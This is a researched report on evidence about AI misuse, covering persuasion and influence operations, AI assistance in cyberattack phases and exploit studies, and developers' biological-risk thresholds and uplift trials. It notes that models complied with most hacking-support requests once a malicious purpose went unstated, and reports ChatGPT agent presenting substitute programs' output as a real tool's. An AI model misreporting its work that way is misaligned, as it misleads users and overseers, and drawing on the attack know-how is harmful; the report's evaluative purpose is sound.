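Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on political issues. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

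The effect on a whole electorate is roughly the share of voters reached multiplied by the effect that remains when they vote. If 5% of voters had one such conversation the day before an election, the average opinion would move by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.6 points. If they had it several months earlier, the average would move by about 0.1 points. These points measure agreement with a policy, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing their vote.

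Even 5% may be too high. Participants in the trials were paid, and the conversations on political issues typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign has to find people willing to do that unpaid, on platforms that try to remove fake accounts, while its opponents try to persuade the same voters and may use the same AI. Repeated conversations could make up for some of the decay, but nobody has tested this yet. The trials provide good evidence that AI can persuade people who are paying attention, but little evidence of how many people would pay attention, which could matter more in an election.

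### Whom influence operations have reached

Covert influence operations have tried AI. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that the company disrupted since the start of that year, though some of them used its models for hacking. The uses have since become more elaborate. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used fake American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms.

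Google's reports show the same pattern. Its May 2026 report said that pro-Russian campaigns had used cloned voices and fabricated clips to impersonate journalists, according to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*. By September, Iranian operators were using language models to write detailed prompts for image generators, down to lighting and skin texture, to produce realistic faces for fake accounts, according to ynet's Hebrew-language report *גוגל*. In November Google again reported increased use of AI in information operations, but the development it singled out as a first was in hacking, where attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws (summarised in Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026)). Automation increases an influence operation's output, but not necessarily its readership.

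Influence campaigns that use AI have usually reached small audiences where investigators have measured them. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very likely from Russia, that had generated comments for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The campaign was unusually elaborate but appears to have reached "relatively small audiences". Its Telegram channels had larger followings, of about 10,000 to 20,000 each, according to The Hacker News. Follower counts are a poor measure of influence, since some followers may be fake and others may already agree with the message.

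Analysts disagree about what AI has changed. *Cheap Tricks*, from Graphika, a company that studies online networks, finds that AI has made influence operations cheaper and helped them grow quickly, with campaigns putting quantity ahead of quality. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* finds that Russian and Chinese accounts on X are behaving more like real people, partly to avoid detection. Both could be true of different operators. But if the second trend is common, companies will tend to catch the clumsier campaigns, whose small audiences will understate what the better ones achieve.

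The known operations have also relied mainly on posts and comments, although the trials found conversation considerably more persuasive. That may be changing, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of covert operations using AI to converse with the public. So far there is good evidence that influence operations use AI, some evidence that it saves them work, and very little evidence that it has helped them change many people's minds.

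### Total harm or single catastrophes

Fraud has real victims and losses, but hardly anyone has measured how much AI added to them. Large, careful trials have tested AI persuasion, but no one has shown that it affected a major public decision. Developers' thresholds add little to the evidence on either. No known AI-assisted fraud comes close to the $1 billion single-incident threshold in the California and New York laws, and the Hong Kong theft was about one-fortieth of that amount.

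One response is that the single-incident rule is the wrong test, because losing your savings is just as bad whether the thief robs thousands of others separately or all at once. The losses also recur every year and fall heavily on older people. Americans aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints mentioning AI in 2025 but suffered 39% of the losses, about $112,000 each on average. Governments that wait for a catastrophe before acting, when one may never happen, could overlook billions of dollars in harm that is already happening.

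The case for giving single events more weight is mainly about risk. Suppose a million people each have an independent 1% chance of losing $100,000 to fraud this year. The expected loss is $1 billion, and the actual total will almost certainly be within 3% of that. Now suppose there is a 1% chance of one disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is the same, but in most years nothing happens, and in a bad year the loss is a hundred times larger. Insurers and banks can plan for the frauds and learn from each year's cases. A disaster might overwhelm the institutions that have to respond to it, and a pandemic cannot be reversed, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze a fraudulent transfer.

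This argument is weaker if the frauds are not independent. One criminal group with a very good automated system could defraud many people in the same month, before banks adapted, and the losses would then look more like a single event. The argument also applies only when the expected losses are similar. If the chance of the disaster were one in a million, its expected cost would be $100,000, and fraud would deserve far more attention.

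On balance, total harm is the better way to judge the damage AI misuse has already done, and fraud should rank high on that measure even though the data are poor. The possibility of a single catastrophe is a better reason to prepare in advance, because preparation can't wait until the first one has happened.

Elections do not fit neatly into either approach. Persuasion moves many voters slightly, but the result is a single decision that can be hard to undo. An average shift of 0.1 points would not change the outcome of most elections, but it could decide a very close one, and a law that measures harm only in deaths and financial losses would not cover it.

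## Parts of a cyberattack, 2023 to mid-2025

A convincing phishing message can get a criminal into a company's network, but most of the work of a serious intrusion comes before and after that. Between 2023 and mid-2025, language models became useful for several steps of such an intrusion, including a few that take real skill. The capability was still partial, because the models seldom got from one step to the next without a person's help.

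### The steps of an intrusion

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, where the attacker learns what software an organisation runs, which of its machines face the internet and who works there. The attacker then gains first access, for example by tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting a flaw in a server that nobody has updated. This often provides only an ordinary user's account, so the next step is to raise privileges, which means gaining an administrator's powers. The attacker then moves from machine to machine to reach the goal, such as a customer database to copy or backups to destroy before demanding a ransom. The attacker has to do all of this without the defenders noticing.

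Each step depends on what the attacker learned earlier. A password from one machine may open another three steps later, but only if the attacker remembers it and thinks to try it. Most early tests of AI covered single steps, so they did not measure the ability to join steps together.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

The most common test was capture the flag, which researchers took from human hacking contests. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a program or machine with a deliberate weakness. A contestant who produces the text has almost certainly found a way in. Software can mark the answers, so evaluators can easily give the same puzzles to every new model.

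In May 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported that publicly available models could solve simple puzzles of the kind aimed at high-school students but struggled with university-level ones (AISI, 2024). The models did about as well on AISI's private puzzles as on public ones, so they probably weren't just repeating solutions from their training data.

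These puzzles leave out much of what makes hacking difficult. The contestant knows that there is a weakness and roughly where to look, whereas a real network may have hundreds of machines with nothing useful on them. In the puzzles, nobody is watching for intruders and a failed attempt has no consequences. A high score therefore shows skill at exploiting a weakness in a small space, but not that the model could choose a target, find the weak machine or avoid getting caught.

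### Known flaws, with and without a description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024) came closer to real hacking. Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 15 known flaws (n-days, which they call one-days), nearly all in open-source software such as website plug-ins and a Python package. They set up vulnerable copies of the software on isolated machines and built a simple agent, a language model that can use tools and act on the results. The agent had a web browser, a command line, web search and the published description of each flaw.

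With GPT-4 as its model, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts. With GPT-3.5 or any of eight open-weight models, it exploited none. GPT-4's success rate on a single attempt was 40%. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance, five attempts would succeed

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

of the time, which is close to the actual result. Much of the headline figure therefore came from trying again. That is easy on a test copy, but on a live system each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

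An average attempt cost $3.52 and 40% of attempts succeeded, so a successful exploit cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would take half an hour and cost $25. Saving about $16 per exploit matters to someone attacking thousands of websites, but hardly at all to someone pursuing one valuable target.

When the researchers removed the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw in 15. It identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of them. Fang and colleagues suspected that the agent had trouble planning and exploring, partly because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

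Another possible explanation is that the agent used the descriptions to look up working exploits online. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits, most only a few lines long, for 11 of the flaws. The official database entries linked to these exploits, and the agent could search the web. Without a description, it would not have known what to look up. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw but no web search, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supplied.

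Fang and colleagues had partly guarded against memorisation, since 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent exploited nine of those 11, but it may still have looked up the answers. The researchers did not publish their code, their prompts or the model's outputs, so Rohlf could not check what the agent had done.

Rohlf's objection weakens the claim that GPT-4 could work out exploits by itself more than the claim that it could help criminals, who also have web search. But it does mean that GPT-4 saved labour for someone who could have copied the public exploit anyway, rather than giving them a new ability.

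In June an overlapping group tried to improve the agent's planning by having several agents work together. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), these teams did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier set-ups on 14 real flaws. For scale, multiplying the April study's 7% by 4.3 gives about 30%, although the two studies used different sets of flaws. The gain came from organising the agents better, so tests with a simple agent had probably underestimated what the models could do.

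### Big Sleep finds a new flaw

Both Illinois studies used flaws that people had already found. In October 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's security research team Project Zero, found a new one in SQLite, a widely used open-source database program. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it should not touch. The program's developers fixed the SQLite flaw the day they received the report, before it reached an official release, so no users were affected.

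People did a good deal to set up the search. They chose SQLite after another team's AI system found a less serious flaw in it during a competition. They collected recent changes to its code, removed the trivial ones and asked the agent to look for related mistakes that might remain. Human researchers often work this way, because one flaw tends to have others like it nearby. The team thought this approach suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because a concrete starting point removes much of the uncertainty.

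The agent still did impressive work within that search. Running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, it read a change to the code, guessed what might have gone wrong and wrote a test. The test failed because it needed a component that wasn't installed, so the agent searched the code for a substitute and tried again. It eventually crashed the program through a slightly different flaw from the one it had been looking for, and explained the cause accurately. The team judged the flaw likely to be exploitable, but the agent did not produce a working attack.

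Project Zero also looked for the flaw by fuzzing, the standard automated method, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see what breaks it. The fuzzer did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. However, the team admitted that this fuzzer was not ideal for a database language, and thought that one designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as the agent. So in 2024 AI had found a real flaw that other tools had missed, but it had not become the best way to find flaws.

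By July 2025 Google was using Big Sleep against a live threat. Its intelligence staff had found signs that attackers were preparing to exploit a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. Colleagues used Big Sleep to identify it, according to The Hacker News (2025). Here too people gave the agent a starting point, in this case the traces the attackers had left. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the real world.

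### Rising success on apprentice-level tasks

Single discoveries show what a model can do at its best. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives a better idea of the general rate of progress. AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels, for technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners and experts. An apprentice has less than a year of experience, and an expert typically has more than ten.

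In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and in early 2024 just over 10%. By 2025 they completed 50% on average, and one model became the first to complete any expert-level tasks. AISI also estimated how long each task would take a human expert. The length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length doubled at least every eight months.

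Even these scores may understate what the models can do. AISI researchers spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, and its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also needed only about 13% as much text processing as before to reach a 25% success rate, which made the same work much cheaper. A determined attacker could make similar improvements without waiting for a better model.

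Longer attacks were still difficult for models. AISI built a cyber range with nine flags and reported results for the first three, each of which required a sequence of actions. Over time, models found the easiest of the three more often, but their success rates on the other two remained low. AISI tested each flag separately, so these results don't include the extra difficulty of completing one stage and using what it revealed in the next. In 2026, AISI found that later models did much better at multi-step attacks.

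### Google DeepMind's framework

A model can get better at puzzles without getting better at the parts of an attack that matter. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (March 2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to tell the difference. They argued that the main danger was a collapse in the cost of steps that had always been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills. They compared their method to the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. The researchers wanted to track how AI changed the cost of a basket of typical attacks.

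To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff and involving actors from over 20 countries. They also used records of major incidents. They chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
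- intercepting communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which sends unauthorised commands to a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page.

The researchers next asked which phases of an attack cost the most. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the time and money needed to repeat 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. To keep the estimates comparable, the experts assumed that a Google security expert of average skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted working days into dollars at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. They used a standard seven-phase model of an attack, which gives more weight to preparation than the steps above and has no separate phase for moving through a network.

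| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Prepares malware or an exploit | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 of 13 | 18% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run the attack | 4 of 13 | 10% |
| Delivery | Gets the malware or exploit to the target | 4 of 13 | 8% |
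| Command and control | Communicates with the hacked machines | 3 of 13 | 6% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 of 13 | 3% |

These shares limit how much AI could save an attacker who can already carry out every phase. If AI made weaponisation free in an attack with the average costs, the total cost would fall by 36%, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks (1 / (1 − 0.36)). Making installation free would save very little. But even a cheap phase can stop an attacker who doesn't know how to do it.

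The estimates are rough. One or two experts made them for each attack, with another giving feedback or comparing notes, and a single attack could change an average a lot. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%.

Finally, the researchers chose 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks, and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11, including both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate varied by skill:

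- 40% at operational security, which includes avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible
- 30% at developing malware
- 11% at gathering information
- 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities.

These percentages would fit 6 successes out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, for a total of 11 out of 50. If those are the counts, one more success would have doubled the score for exploitation, so the ranking is only suggestive. The researchers thought the model might have done better at operational security because those tasks required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. On other tasks, it often mistyped a command, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of something that didn't work. The limit of 30 commands per challenge may also have prevented some solutions, since one of the successful attacks in Fang and colleagues' study took 100 steps.

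Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not yet give them breakthrough capabilities. They thought evaluators had focused on AI's ability to exploit flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access, where AI showed significant potential. Their test results support this for evasion, but the support for reconnaissance comes more from real attackers' attempts to use AI than from the model's score of 11%.

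The framework improves on a general puzzle score because it is based on what would make real attacks cheaper. But its last stage still relied on puzzles. The researchers proposed measuring how much time and money AI would save at each bottleneck, but they reported how often a model succeeded, which is only indirect evidence of savings.

### Do such tests measure risk?

A month earlier, two Cisco researchers had argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) that the field was wrong to measure capability alone. A risk assessment, they wrote, has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A capability test identifies the hazard and gives a little information about its frequency. It doesn't show how much harm would follow or whether attackers would adopt the technique, which depends on whether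 it saves them money, reaches more victims, is easy to use or helps them avoid defences.

Phishing was their main example. Language models had written fluent phishing emails in several studies, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Another count of phishing attacks fell sharply after March 2023, when a service that gave away free web domains shut down. This suggests that attackers were short of domains, not of well-written emails. However, these counts cover only the number of attacks, and better emails could increase the losses from each one.

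Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading models as assistants to a hacker. They wrote 100 technical requests that an attacker might make during an operation, such as asking for help with a faulty script. None of the requests stated a malicious purpose. The models complied with at least 90% of them, although they had refused most of the requests in an existing test with blunter wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% of the requests correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%.

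Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, although the models nearly always tried to help and two of them were right about half the time. They judged that the models sped up familiar techniques for people who already had some technical knowledge, but did not create new kinds of attack or enable complete beginners to carry out an intrusion.

They also set out the main argument against their position, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. A small change in cost or technology could make an impractical attack practical, and broad testing gives early warning. They accepted that any risk assessment, including their own, will miss things, but replied that researchers have limited time and need some way to decide which defences to work on first.

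The critique is right that a test score is not a measure of risk, and evaluators should stop presenting it as one. But tests can give early warning, which is a strong reason to keep running them. Evidence of adoption arrives only after attackers have started using a technique, which may be too late to prepare. AISI's scores rose steeply between late 2023 and 2025, and anyone waiting for phishing statistics to rise would have missed that. It makes sense to use capability tests to decide what to watch, and evidence about costs and adoption to decide how worried to be.

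### Experts and novices

By mid-2025 AI could help with every main step of an intrusion, but the help was uneven.

| Step | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Real attackers asked AI about target organisations, their staff and known flaws. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 11% on related tests in early 2025. |
| First access | GPT-4 could exploit many known flaws with a description and web search by April 2024. Big Sleep found a new flaw with guidance from experts in October 2024. |
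| Raising privileges and moving through the network | Real attackers asked for commands used to manage Windows networks. Models still struggled with multi-stage tests in 2025. |
| Reaching the goal | Real attackers asked for help finding sensitive documents and copying data out of hacked email accounts. |

The requests in Google's records show what attackers wanted from AI, but not whether it worked.

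Experts were best placed to benefit, because they could supply what the models lacked. They could tell an agent which flaw to exploit or which part of a program to search, and carry the results to the next step. AI mostly saved them time. A state intelligence service already had people who could do every step, so AI might have let it run more operations with the same staff. Criminals with moderate skills could also save labour, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite evidence that ransomware groups were already using language models to write code.

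Novices got less out of the same tools. If an assistant is right half the time and a job needs five correct answers in a row, it will get all five right only about 3% of the time. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask again, perhaps losing a few minutes. A novice may not notice a mistake until the attack fails, and then may not know which answer was wrong. None of these studies gave beginners an AI model and a realistic network to break into, so the claim that novices gained less is an inference from the models' errors and the judgement of experts. It fits GPT-4's poor results in the known-flaw study without a description of the flaw.

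## Biology reaches the developers' thresholds first, 2025

In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards because their newest models might help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic did so in May, when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July, when it released ChatGPT agent. Language models still struggled to link the steps of a computer intrusion at the time, and OpenAI did not tighten its safeguards over cyber risks until early 2026.

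Both companies said that tests could no longer show that their models were below the threshold, though neither claimed that its model had crossed it. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies reasoned the same way in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and had released every earlier model at ASL-2. The threshold for moving to ASL-3 was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" who want to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. OpenAI set its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices,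 meaning help they could not have found without the model.

| | Anthropic's CBRN-3 | OpenAI's High |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| What the model helps with | Obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| How much it must help | "Significantly" | "Meaningful" |
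| Baseline for comparison | Tools available in 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |

The two definitions are similar, but small differences in wording could matter. Anthropic's report uses the words "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so a model that helped a lot with only one of these might qualify. The Claude 4 system card, a technical report published with the model, instead describes helping people to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. This standard is much harder to meet because it covers the whole attack chain.

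In practice, both companies were mostly testing biology. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological ones. OpenAI considered biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and used its biology results to judge the whole category.

### Why cyber came later

Cyber could not have come first at Anthropic, because the company's policy set no formal cyber threshold. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges and was the first Claude model to solve one without assistance. Anthropic concluded that the model's cyber capabilities were not catastrophically risky, but even a much better result would not have crossed a threshold. The date of Anthropic's decision is therefore poor evidence that its models were further ahead in biology than in hacking.

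OpenAI had thresholds for both biology and cyber, so the order in which its models reached them is more informative. ChatGPT agent did about as well as the company's earlier o3 model on cyber tests, and OpenAI placed both models below its High threshold for cyber. In a simulated network modelled on a small online retailer, none of the models tested could complete the attack, even with a rough plan, unless the evaluators gave them part of the solution code. However, the biology and cyber thresholds set different standards, so the order is only a rough guide.

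Google DeepMind's models reached the company's alert for cyber before the one covering biology, the reverse of the order at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind sets an alert below each of its critical capability levels to warn that a model may soon reach the level itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert in the first half of 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August.

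The companies also had reasons to look hardest at biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons can't do, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered some of the practical barriers. The first reason is about severity, not timing. It justifies accepting less uncertainty about biology than about other risks, and a company that does so will take precautions against biological risks sooner, even if capabilities are advancing at the same speed in each area.

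### What Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic uses rule-out tests to show that a model is safely below a threshold and rule-in tests to show that it has crossed one. A model that fails a rule-out test probably lacks the dangerous ability. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need trials with people and are much harder to run. As models improve, they start to pass the rule-out tests, and the company may then lack strong enough evidence to determine whether they have crossed the threshold.

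This happened with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic used two long virology tasks, which covered design work on a computer and written laboratory protocols. It treated scores below 50% as ruling the danger out and scores above 80% as pointing towards ASL-3. In the best of several attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, scored 55% and about 64%. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the models over three days and thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. They also found that both models made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

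Other results were less worrying. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Two older Claude models had done slightly better. Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people had graded it by hand. The company released Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 and Opus 4 at ASL-3.

The decision came partly from Anthropic's choice, after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to prepare the stronger protections before it knew whether it would need them. It wanted to find and fix their weaknesses early. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic still had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that it didn't. The protections included classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were meant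 to stop long, detailed assistance with a weapon, not to block every isolated fact that anyone could look up.

### Anthropic's planning trial

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic's contractors recruited groups of eight to ten participants and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans on how well they handled the key steps.

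| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of at least 5, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out ASL-3.

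That caution was sensible, because the ratio is very imprecise. Anthropic gives margins of 13 percentage points either way for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. If the true averages were 38% for the internet group and 50% for the Opus 4 group, the ratio would be only 1.3. If they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range between them includes both of Anthropic's limits. The ratio is most sensitive to the internet group's score, because that score is the denominator.

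Another problem is that no result could have reached the upper limit if 100% is the highest possible score. The control group averaged 25%, so a ratio of 5 would have required a score of 125%. A raw uplift of 0.8, if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, would have required 105%. The trial could raise or lower Anthropic's concern, but it could not have shown by the company's own standard that the model was dangerous.

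Every plan also contained critical failures, although those written by participants who used Claude had substantially fewer. A plan that scored 63% might therefore have had no chance of working.

Even so, the gap between the groups is much larger than any in the planning trials of 2023 models, in which neither RAND nor OpenAI found a significant benefit. The trials differed in their participants, tasks and grading, so the change can't be attributed entirely to better models. But Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 under the same rubric as Opus 4, and the rise between them suggests that models were quickly getting better at helping with planning.

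Few other companies were running such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI had run one with GPT-4, so the comparison seems to cover only more recent models. Without such a trial, a developer has to rely mainly on test questions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known set of such questions is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It tests whether someone can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. A question combines text with an image and asks which of several statements are true. In the hardest version, which Anthropic used, an answer is marked correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists whom SecureBio tested on questions in their own specialities averaged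 22.1%.

That score makes the experts sound worse than they were. Suppose a question has five statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 75% of the time. The chance of getting the whole question right is

0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

if the judgements are independent. Someone who guessed at random would get about 3%.

OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025, about twice the experts' average, and outscored 94% of the virologists on questions chosen to match their specialities. Under the same assumptions, a score of 43.8% corresponds to judging about 85% of statements correctly (0.85⁵ ≈ 44%). The model did better than the experts, but because the scoring gives no partial credit, a ten-point improvement on each statement appears as a doubled score.

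Claude models went from below the experts' average on the VCT to comfortably above it within a year. Anthropic considered the test saturated by the time it tested Opus 4, because even Sonnet 3.7 had passed the experts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, treats the VCT as an exception among biology tests, most of which models had saturated quickly. The two mostly disagree about what "saturated" means. For Anthropic, the test stopped being useful for ruling out danger once models beat the experts. Epoch AI was asking how close models were to a perfect score, and on the VCT they were still far from one. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's later evaluations, reports VCT scores of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

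A high score on the VCT is better evidence of danger than a high score on a test of textbook facts, because a novice working alone is likely to get stuck on troubleshooting. But the test gives the model a description and picture of the problem. In a real laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and describe them accurately before a model can help.

### OpenAI's "High" for ChatGPT agent

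ChatGPT agent, which could research a subject across many websites, operate a web browser and run code, was the first product that OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already nearly at the High threshold, and that a series of small improvements could take a model over it even if no single one looked important.

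The test results support the description of a small improvement:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
- On questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, it and the other models beat the score of an 80th-percentile expert with a doctorate (63%) but not the experts' consensus answers (80%).

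ChatGPT agent's clearest gain over o3 was in finding information. SecureBio chose ten very difficult biology questions that required a thorough search of scientific papers. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, ChatGPT agent failed as well. It seems to have been better than o3 at searching the literature but no better at virology. Better searching could still matter to an attacker, since much of the help a novice needs may be scattered across obscure publications.

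The agent was also unreliable in ways that a novice might not notice. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real tool's. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also judged that some of its mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

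When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it made the same precautionary decision, in nearly the same words, about the version called gpt-5-thinking. By then the designation no longer set one product apart from the company's other leading models.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. It asked them for the annual chance that people would cause a biological catastrophe, defined as more than 100,000 deaths or more than $1 trillion in damage, and how that chance would change if AI matched a top team of human experts on the VCT.

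| | Annual risk without that capability | Annual risk with it | Risk over ten years, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median specialist | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% and 14% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | 0.7% | 4% and 7% |

The ten-year figures assume that the annual risk stays constant. Most participants did not expect AI to match such a team on this test until 2030 or later, but o3's results suggest that it had reached roughly that level in 2025. By the participants' own estimates, the risk should therefore already have risen fivefold.

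The 1.5% does not apply directly to 2025, however, because people who expected the capability in the 2030s were probably imagining AI that was also better at many other things, such as guiding laboratory work or running long projects. The models that passed the test early did not have all of those abilities. The superforecasters' estimate also rose much less than the specialists', which suggests that people disagreed about how informative a test score was. The survey is good evidence that experts were surprised, but weaker evidence about the size of the risk.

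Forecasts of the threshold itself are harder to score. After the release of GPT-5, one independent forecaster expected AI to be able to guide novices through acquiring and using a known biological weapon by late 2025. By then OpenAI was treating its leading models as though they might be able to do this. But the 153-person trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on whether people completed laboratory work, which suggests the date was too early, at least for those models. Amodei's 2023 prediction fared similarly at first. The period in which he expected models to fill in all the missing steps began in July 2025, two months after a trial in which every plan written with Claude still had critical failures.

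### Hands-on skill, materials and release

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. For example, a biologist may recognise from a slight change in appearance that a reaction has finished. Experts disagree about how much a lack of this knowledge would hold a novice back. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in which some participants had Claude and others had only the internet. The pilot showed no sign of uplift, mainly because everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might matter less than many people think. This is weak evidence, because the pilot had only eight participants and fairly basic tasks, and harder procedures could give a very different result.

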